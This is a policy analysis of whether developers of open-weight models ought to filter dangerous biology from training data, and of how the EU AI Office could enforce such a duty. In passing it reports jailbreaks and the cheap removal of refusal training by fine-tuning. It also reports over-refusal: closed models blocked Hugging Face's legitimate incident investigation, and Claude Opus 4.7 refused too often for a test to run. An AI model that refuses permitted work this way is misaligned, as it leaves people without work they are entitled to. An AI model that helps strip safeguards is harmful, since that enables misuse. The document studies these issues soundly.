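Some capable open-weight models refuse few requests even before anyone alters them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models' safeguards did, although it seemed more resistant to jailbreaking than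 other Chinese open-weight models.

In tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the cybersecurity test on it.

A 2026 commentary from the think tank CNAS goes further and calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak", citing five CAISI reports. Its author wants the United States to act against China's AI developers. CAISI itself judged GLM-5.2's safeguards and security to be mixed.

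GLM-5.2 matters for the argument about filtering because it is far more capable than gpt-oss was. OpenAI already treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological and chemical risk, and protected it with refusal training, real-time monitoring and action against accounts. If an open-weight model reaches a similar level in biology, refusal training is the only one of these protections that can be released with it, and users can remove it. Whether Z.ai filtered dangerous biology out of the training data would then be one of the most important things to know about GLM-5.2. Refusal tests can't show this, so someone would have to test the model's knowledge of dangerous biology directly.

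*BioTIER* (2026) tested whether 52 models refuse risky biology requests without also refusing harmless ones. The larger gpt-oss model scored 47.1%, the best result for any open-weight model, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 33.4%. The benchmark measures refusals, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss extensively to refuse, so the higher score doesn't show that OpenAI's filter worked.

*BioTIER* also shows that a developer that keeps its model's weights can add safeguards after release. In a July 2026 rerun of the test, API-level refusals for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from zero to almost 100%. Google could presumably make this change for all its customers at once. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, couldn't do the same for copies that people have already downloaded. The security company Mindgard got Kimi 2.6 to produce dangerous information and reported the problem, but CBS News found that Moonshot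 had not replied. Even a quick fix would have reached downloaded copies only if their users chose to install it.

### Whether filtering is part of the state of the art

The Code's "state of the art" goes beyond accepted best practice, so the number of companies that filter doesn't determine whether filtering is part of it. A method that few developers use could qualify if research shows that it works better than the alternatives, and even universal use wouldn't guarantee that a method qualifies.

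The case for including filtering is strongest for open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists training data curation as a way to make them more resistant to tampering, and cites the fine-tuning results of O'Brien and colleagues. Because this is a list of research priorities, including filtering suggests that experts consider the method promising but don't regard the problem as solved.

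The Frontier Model Forum is more reserved about filtering. It warns that removing all dual-use material would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security, and recommends combining filtering with other safeguards. It adds that developers currently rely more on measures after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably. That is a sensible reason to put monitoring first if a company runs the model on its own servers, but it doesn't apply if the company publishes the weights.

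Developers' practices and recommendations therefore fit the earlier reading of the Code. Filtering is one option among several for a closed model, but a signatory that wants to publish the weights of a model that can help with biological weapons would struggle to explain why it hadn't filtered its training data.

Web access could weaken this conclusion, since a filtered model may be able to look up information that was removed from its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that human experts are better than novices at finding specialist information online, so a model trained on little virology may also search for it badly, but the paper cites no direct test of this in large models. This matters particularly for gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to use a browser. If a filtered model with a browser did nearly as well as an unfiltered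 one, filtering would add little to the safety of such models.

By itself, a developer's statement that it filtered its data shows only that it considered the risk before training. Anthropic's two-step filter, which had disappointing results, illustrates why the statement does not show that the model lacks the filtered knowledge. To support that conclusion, the developer would have to remove the model's refusals, test its knowledge of the filtered material, and then try to teach it whatever is missing.

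Few developers of open-weight models publish tests that suit this kind of release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) argues that existing evaluations, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights, and proposes four practices in response. It reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, and found that one met all four practices and most met none.

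## Arguments for and against exempting base and open models

The Act exempts developers of smaller open-source models from some duties but has no separate exemption for base models. Some governments and companies have argued for much lighter rules, while others think the existing rules leave too many gaps. Much of this debate is about openness in general, so it only partly addresses whether developers should have to filter their training data.

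### Regulating uses instead of models

In November 2023, when negotiators were deciding how the Act should treat foundation models, France, Germany and Italy argued in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) that the risks lie in the applications of AI and not in the technology itself. A model that has learned a lot of virology harms nobody until someone uses it. One person might use it to help design a vaccine and another to help plan an attack, and a rule about uses can treat them differently.

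The three governments wanted every developer of a foundation model to publish a model card, a short description of what the model can and can't do. Codes of conduct would cover the rest, with no sanctions at first. They called this "mandatory self-regulation" and opposed having two tiers of model. An official in the European Parliament told Euractiv (2023) that the paper was "a declaration of war". Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, called the choice between innovation and regulation a false dichotomy, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). The three governments lost on all the main points, since the final Act has two tiers, binding duties and fines.

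Regulating uses of a model works well when any harm would come through a law-abiding company's product. A regulator can inspect a hiring tool, for example, and order its maker to fix it. Someone trying to make a pathogen has no product to inspect and is already committing a crime. For this kind of misuse, regulators can expect compliance from the model's developer but not from anyone downstream.

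The three governments accepted part of this objection. They wanted the codes of conduct to protect foundation models against abuse, and they suggested that model cards include the results of security testing. So they agreed that developers should do something about the model itself, and disagreed mainly about binding rules and penalties. Their examples of model card contents didn't include the training data.

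### The open letter of July 2026

The next big argument took place in the United States. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best US models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open models, and on 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 77 signatories three days later (PPC Land, 2026) and more than 270 by 3 August (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026).

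The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. They said open weights also let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They added that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws that a closed developer might miss. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of published weights and altered versions are hard to trace. But they asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" rather than prohibition.

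The letter doesn't mention filtering, and signing it is compatible with filtering training data. EleutherAI, which helped build the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*, signed it, as did OpenAI, which filtered the data for gpt-oss.

The request for demonstrated harms is harder to reconcile with filtering, because a developer has to filter before training, when its model has not yet harmed anyone. If legislators waited until someone had carried out an attack with an open model, a filtering rule would come too late for every model already published.

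Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought that banning US businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt.

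Amodei agreed with much of the letter, but not with the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas developing and distributing a defence takes years. He said that testing should settle the matter.

Both sides have commercial interests. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) points out that open models increase demand for Microsoft's cloud services and Nvidia's chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and The Week's *AI* quotes the founder of one AI start-up as saying regulation would be "great for Anthropic". These interests are a reason to check both sides' factual claims carefully, but they don't show which claims are right.

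### What open and unfiltered models are good for

Some research on how models work requires access to the weights. Hospitals can run open models on their own computers without sending patient records elsewhere, and developers can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists many such benefits. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models.

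Open models have also been useful for defence. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models after OpenAI agents hacked into its servers, but the models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reported. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments can also run gpt-oss on classified networks, cut off from the internet, without negotiating a usage policy with OpenAI.

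Most of these benefits come from having the weights, so a filtered model provides them too. The last example shows this, since OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes gains little if the model can also explain how to make a virus spread more easily.

Filtering would do the most harm to people who work on the filtered subject, such as vaccine researchers. This is a serious problem in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities so closely connected. The case for an exemption from filtering is therefore much stronger in cybersecurity than in the most dangerous parts of biology.

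A related objection is that filters remove legitimate science by mistake. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* couldn't rule out a loss of scientific knowledge that would matter to specialists.

Supporters of filtering might reply that specialists can fine-tune the model on the papers they need, but anything that makes it easy for a university to restore the filtered knowledge also makes it easy for an attacker with the same papers. Filtering helps only if legitimate researchers can get the material and the expertise much more easily than attackers can. This may well be true for unpublished laboratory know-how, but it isn't for viral genomes in public databases.

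### The burden on small and European developers

Computing power is a minor part of the cost of filtering. The harder part for a small company would be hiring people who can identify dangerous biology, check the classifier's mistakes and test whether fine-tuning restores the missing knowledge. European companies would fall further behind if they had to filter and their competitors elsewhere didn't. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, made this argument more generally in 2023. According to DailyAI, he told Reuters that regulating applications was the way to compete in the "top AI league worldwide".

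This is a good argument against a filtering duty for every provider, and it would have applied to Parliament's proposed Article 28b if that article had required filtering. The argument is much weaker for the upper tier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A company that can spend that much can also afford to hire biologists. The two-tier system, which France, Germany and Italy opposed, now exempts most small developers from the only duty that might require them to filter.

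Small companies that build on other people's models worry that they would lose a cheap alternative to paying for access if stricter rules led large developers to keep their weights private. A coalition of 200 smaller tech companies told the US administration that restricting open-weight models would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading. Filtering affects these companies much less than a ban would, and it could help them if it made developers more willing to publish their weights.

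### Information that is available elsewhere

Defenders of an exemption also argue that leaving information out of one model achieves little when people can find it in a library or get it from another model. In 2024, a US government agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). But the agency also recommended building the capacity to monitor open models and act as they became more capable. Open models have improved a great deal since then, so the NTIA's conclusion is weak evidence about current ones.

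The argument is strongest when an equally capable, unfiltered model is already available for download. A single developer that filters its data then gives up some usefulness and makes the world only slightly safer. The difficulty is that small increases in risk add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. Suppose that ten successive releases each raised the risk of an attack by 5%:

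1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

Each release would look acceptable compared with the one before it, but together they would raise the risk by 63%. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, the baseline for the next comparison can only rise.

A legal duty deals with this better than voluntary restraint because it also applies to competitors. But the Act covers only models on the EU market, and an attacker can use a model from anywhere. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it has an interest in preventing them. Without such cooperation, a European filtering duty would mostly reduce the risk from future models that are better than those available elsewhere.

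### The case against an exemption

The main argument against an exemption is that a developer can't correct its mistakes after publishing the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and restored the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss, whose larger version had more than 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which deters casual users, but a determined person can get a copy elsewhere.

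Supporters of open weights point out that closed models aren't entirely safe either, because someone could steal them, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025. They can also argue that permanence is part of the appeal, since no supplier can take the model away from its users. Permanence is a strong reason to do the safety work before release, but it doesn't show that publishing weights is wrong.

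Companies further down the supply chain can't filter the training data instead, because downloading a base model gives them its weights but not the trillions of tokens it was trained on. They can try to make the model unlearn dangerous material, but Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. Screening their own chatbots' output doesn't affect other copies of the model. They could insist on filtered models, but they have little reason to, because the victims of an attack would mostly be people other than their customers.

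It would also be hard to hold anyone else legally responsible. In 2025, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* assumed that few or no modifications used enough compute to make the modifier responsible for systemic risk.

Safeguards that developers add after pre-training are a poor substitute for filtering. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Tse and colleagues add that ordinary users don't need this skill, because one competent team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone.

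The same problem applies to filters. If one team trained the missing biology back into a model and published the result, the filter would no longer protect against anyone who could find that copy. Filtering therefore makes only the first successful attack harder. This weakens the case for treating a filter as sufficient, but it doesn't justify exempting developers from having to protect their models at all.

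A special exemption for base models would also create a bad incentive. A developer could take on lighter duties by publishing only the base model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and letting another company turn it into a chatbot. Developers might still publish chat versions, because most people find them easier to use, but no such exemption has ever existed, so nobody knows how they would respond. Legislators could instead help scientists who study base models through a narrower research exclusion, which the Act already has.

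### Proposals between exemption and prohibition

One compromise is to filter only narrow, high-risk topics, such as methods for making pathogens more transmissible, and keep the rest of biology. This would do the least damage to medicine. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from the existing studies that filtering out whole scientific domains gives more durable protection than filtering out niche topics. A model that knows a lot of general virology presumably needs less help to learn the filtered topics. Legislators who want a narrow filter may therefore have to accept less durable protection.

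Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, as Tse and colleagues describe. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company planned to publish the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends staged releases, along with support for defenders and research into separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence.

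Staged release gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer find problems while it can still change its plans. But this protection ends once the weights are public, and the tests come too late to filter the training data cheaply. Staged release works best alongside filtering, or when the developer is willing to keep the weights private if the tests go badly.

Another option is to publish a filtered model and give vetted researchers an unfiltered version. Steph Guerra of RAND favours managed access over blanket prohibitions and cites the precedent of human genome data, which scientists can use under privacy controls without all of it being put on the internet. Roland and colleagues' modular training method could save the cost of a second training run.

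If only legitimate researchers could have the unfiltered model, someone would have to decide who qualifies, and a cautious committee might well favour famous universities over small laboratories in poorer countries. A single leaked copy of the weights would also defeat the restriction. The developer can reduce that risk by keeping the unfiltered model on its own servers, but researchers who need to examine the weights would then need some other form of access.

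The last proposal is to base duties on what a model can do rather than on whether it is open. Amodei's testing requirement follows this principle. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) criticises people who treat openness as a goal in itself and proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights. Tse and colleagues also want lighter duties for models well below the frontier, but they think open models should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than closed ones, because their developers can't monitor users or block answers. Notably, a company that publishes its own weights endorsed this position.

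Tse and colleagues disagree with Amodei less than it seems. If testers fine-tune a model before measuring its capabilities, as an attacker would, and regulators accept the same level of remaining risk from every model, open models will automatically face stricter conditions without a separate rule for openness. This approach seems the best basis for law among the four proposals, and it is close to the existing approach in the Act and the Code. Its main weakness for filtering is that a regulator has only forecasts, such as planned compute, to rely on before training.

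Some critics object to any compulsory testing. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could resolve some of these disputes, but others turn on what people value.

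| Disputed premise | Type | What would help to resolve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A filtered model is still useful to doctors and biologists | Empirical | Specialists compare filtered and unfiltered versions of a large model |
| Attackers would struggle to collect the missing material | Empirical | Researchers measure the time and expertise it takes |
| Open models help defenders more than attackers | Empirical, and the answer may differ between fields | Records of cyberattacks, and safe substitutes for tests in biology |
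| Developers will cut corners if base models are exempt | Empirical | Experience in countries with different rules |
| A developer is responsible for crimes that others commit with its model | Value | Mostly moral and legal argument |
| Regulators should wait for demonstrated harm | Value | A view about who should bear the risk of error |

The fear that a few companies will control AI raises both an empirical question and a question of values. Economists can study whether open weights increase competition, but they can't say how much extra risk of an attack a society should accept for more competition.

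The question of when to wait for proof matters most for filtering, because the relevant probabilities are so small. Suppose that filtering a model costs society €50 million in lost usefulness, and that a biological attack would cost €500 billion. Filtering is then worthwhile if it prevents more than one attack for every 10,000 models:

€50 million ÷ €500 billion = 0.0001

No experiment can measure a change in risk that small. People who agree about every experiment so far may therefore still disagree about the filter. Those who think restrictions need proof will oppose it, and those who think developers should first show their models are safe will support it.

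## How the AI Office could enforce a filtering requirement

If Article 55 requires some developers to filter, the AI Office has to enforce that requirement under provisions that don't mention training data. Since 2 August 2026, these provisions have allowed the Commission, acting through the AI Office, to demand information, test models, require changes and impose fines.

### From a questionnaire to a fine

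The European Commission will normally begin by requesting information. *Article 91* allows it to request the documentation that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check compliance. It could therefore ask which subjects a filter covered, how many documents the filter removed and how the finished model did on tests of the missing knowledge.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model after consulting the board that represents the member states. *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access that the Commission can demand, including the weights, the source code and the hosting infrastructure. The Commission can also make the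 provider switch off logging, so that the provider can't see what the testers tried. The list doesn't include training data, but it is open-ended, and the Commission could ask about the data under Article 91 anyway.

The European Commission may then use Article 93 of the AI Act to ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power to request compliance does not cover Article 55. To request mitigation, the Commission first needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, so a provider's admission that it filtered nothing isn't enough.

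Oddly, the article sets no such precondition for withdrawal or recall, which are harsher measures. Like every measure under the article, they only have to be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably still expect solid evidence.

A provider that ignores a measure requested by the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same ceiling for refusing information or access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower one. The Commission can also fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, including Article 55, without first requesting a measure. In every case, it has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

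Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and can see the documents mentioned in the findings.

In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens fining proceedings. The implementing regulation allows interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds a prima facie infringement. A provider might challenge this power because a temporary ban arguably goes beyond the procedural rules for evaluations and fines that the Act authorised the Commission to adopt.

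### Who can complain

The AI Office has opened three channels for reports from outsiders. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* compares them.

| Channel | Who can use it | Does it cover model providers' duties? | Anonymous? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Yes, Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Yes | Yes |
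| General complaints tool | Anyone | No | No |

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* explicitly excludes complaints about infringements of Articles 53 to 55. A biosecurity researcher who finds that a published model can provide a lot of information about dangerous viruses therefore has no formal right to complain, but can still write to the AI Office or to a member of the scientific panel.

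Companies that have the right to complain must explain why they qualify and give reasons for the complaint, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They are more likely to complain about missing documentation, which affects their own products, than about virology in the training data. The best source on filtering would probably be an engineer who worked on the data, who could report anonymously through the whistleblower tool.

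### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is too late, because a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests when *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August.

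The later date is probably that of a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places the post on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that she had already told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

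The requests came in two sets. According to the briefing on Mondaq, one covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered companies' compliance with copyright law and required detailed summaries of their training data. It went to companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

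The Commission has said that it wrote to more than 30 companies. In October, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received the safety questions and about 20 had received the questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her account is a better guide than the briefing, which gives the figure of more than 30 for the copyright requests alone. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation.

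Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, companies don't have to answer a simple request, but Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. Under that article, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't.

None of the public accounts mentions filtering out dangerous knowledge. The training-data questions that the Commission has described publicly were about copyright and the summaries. Filtering may still have come up, because the Commission hasn't published the questionnaires and providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

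etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models, and that a spokesman pointed out that it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. In October Virkkunen said that the risks were currently mainly in cybersecurity and named biological weapons as a possible future risk, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

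As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation, formal proceeding or fine involving any model provider. No public enforcement action has concerned filtering for safety.

Enforcement is still at an early stage. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but that none of its early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office is also small. Soares puts its staff at 145, with 34 people in the compliance team and 38 in the safety team. Cases about training summaries will probably come first, because anyone can see that a company hasn't published one, whereas showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen takes specialists and a lot of testing.

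### A dispute over published weights

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier examples publishes its weights in October 2026. The model is above the threshold, the developer hasn't filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, and the model's only safeguard is refusal training.

The AI Office asks how the company curated its data and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company replies that it removed duplicates and spam, and that the model refuses dangerous requests. If that answer is true, the company hasn't broken Article 91, but the AI Office now has good reason to evaluate the model. The office can download the weights like anyone else, fine-tune away the refusals and test whether the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

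If the model can't do this, the complaint about filtering should fail, because the missing filter hasn't created a systemic risk in biology. If it can, the Commission has grounds to request mitigation and must then decide which measures to request.

Withdrawal would stop the company from distributing the model, but other people could still distribute their copies. Article 93 applies to providers, so the Commission could not use it to order a hosting site to delete those copies, though the company could ask the site to do so. Withdrawal would still have some value because it would make the model harder for law-abiding businesses to get.

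**Retraining on filtered data.** Article 93 doesn't limit the kinds of mitigation that the Commission can request, so this isn't ruled out. It would be expensive. If an H100 chip manages 40% of its peak speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the pre-training run would take:

3.6 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds) = 25 million hours

At $4 an hour, the computing alone would cost $100 million. A large developer would probably pay less per hour, but it would also lose months.

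The bigger problem is that retraining would not affect the copies already in circulation, and someone planning an attack would keep using the old model. The company could also argue that, under the Commission's own guidelines, a new large pre-training run starts a new model, so the order would require it to build a different product instead of fixing this one.

**Unlearning.** This would cost much less than retraining, but it would also leave the old copies unchanged, and fine-tuning can often reverse it.

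Under the EU's principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its aim, no more burdensome than necessary and not excessive overall. An order to retrain would probably fail on suitability, at least if it was meant to deal with the published weights. The Commission could much more easily defend an order to stop distributing the model that let the company choose how to return to the market. If the company insisted on publishing the weights, filtering might be its only practical choice.

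The company could also offer to filter the data for its next model. Article 93(3) lets the Commission make such commitments legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their conduct. If the company broke its promise, the Commission could reopen the proceedings. This may be the most realistic way to bind a company to a specific filtering duty, since both sides could agree on it before the next pre-training run, when filtering is still cheap.

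The Commission could still fine the company for the original release. It would have to prove that the company's mitigation was inadequate, which is easier than proving that the Act required a filter. The company would reply that no article mentions filtering, that the Code lists it only as an example and that no court has ruled on the matter. That is a decent argument against a large fine but a weaker defence against a finding of negligence, because developers have known for years that people can remove refusals by fine-tuning.

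The Commission has five years to impose the fine. If the conduct is continuing, the five years start when it ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a total of ten years.

Interim measures are the only power the Commission could use quickly enough to keep the weights from spreading, and it would have to use them before the release. It would therefore have to identify an infringement by a company that hasn't yet put its model on the market, which is difficult because the Act excludes development work.

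### If the model is older

If the company had instead released the same model in July 2025, it would have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Section 5.3 of the European Commission's guidelines applies that deadline to the model's whole lifecycle.

Paragraph 111 adds that providers of these older models don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn material if this isn't possible for past actions, if some information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such cases in their copyright policy and training summary. The paragraph doesn't mention systemic risk.

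The company could cite this passage to argue that the Commission itself regards retraining as an extreme demand. The Commission could answer that it wouldn't have needed an exception for older models if nobody ever had to retrain. Neither inference is very strong, since the passage is mainly about copyright and missing records.

The guidelines make no exception for newer models, but they invite companies that expect difficulties to contact the AI Office early. They also say that companies releasing their first systemic-risk model will receive particular consideration.

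### What the Court of Justice could review

The company could challenge the Commission's decisions before the Court of Justice of the European Union, starting in its lower court, the General Court. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court can review all Commission decisions under the Act. A "request" under Article 93 would probably count as a decision, even if the Commission argued otherwise, because a company that ignores the request can be fined.

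The Court's powers depend on what the company challenges. If it challenges a fine, the Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If it challenges an order to withdraw or retrain the model, the Court can annul the order but can't replace it with its own. The company could also challenge the procedure. Article 94 of the Act gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product supervision, which include a statement of reasons and normally a chance to be heard before the authority acts (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*).

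On the substance, the Court would have to decide whether the duty to mitigate systemic risk extends to the choice of training data, and whether the Commission can hold a company that hasn't signed the Code to a similar standard. The guidelines don't bind the Court on either question. EU courts usually leave the Commission some discretion in complex technical assessments, but they check whether the evidence is accurate, is complete and supports the conclusion. A test showing that the altered model helped novices with realistic laboratory tasks would therefore be much stronger evidence than a high score on multiple-choice questions about viruses.

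Challenging an order in court doesn't suspend it, although the company can ask the Court to suspend it. The company would have a fairly good case for suspending an order to retrain, since it couldn't recover the money and time if it later won. Its case for keeping the download page open would be weaker, because copies made while the Court was deciding would be permanent.
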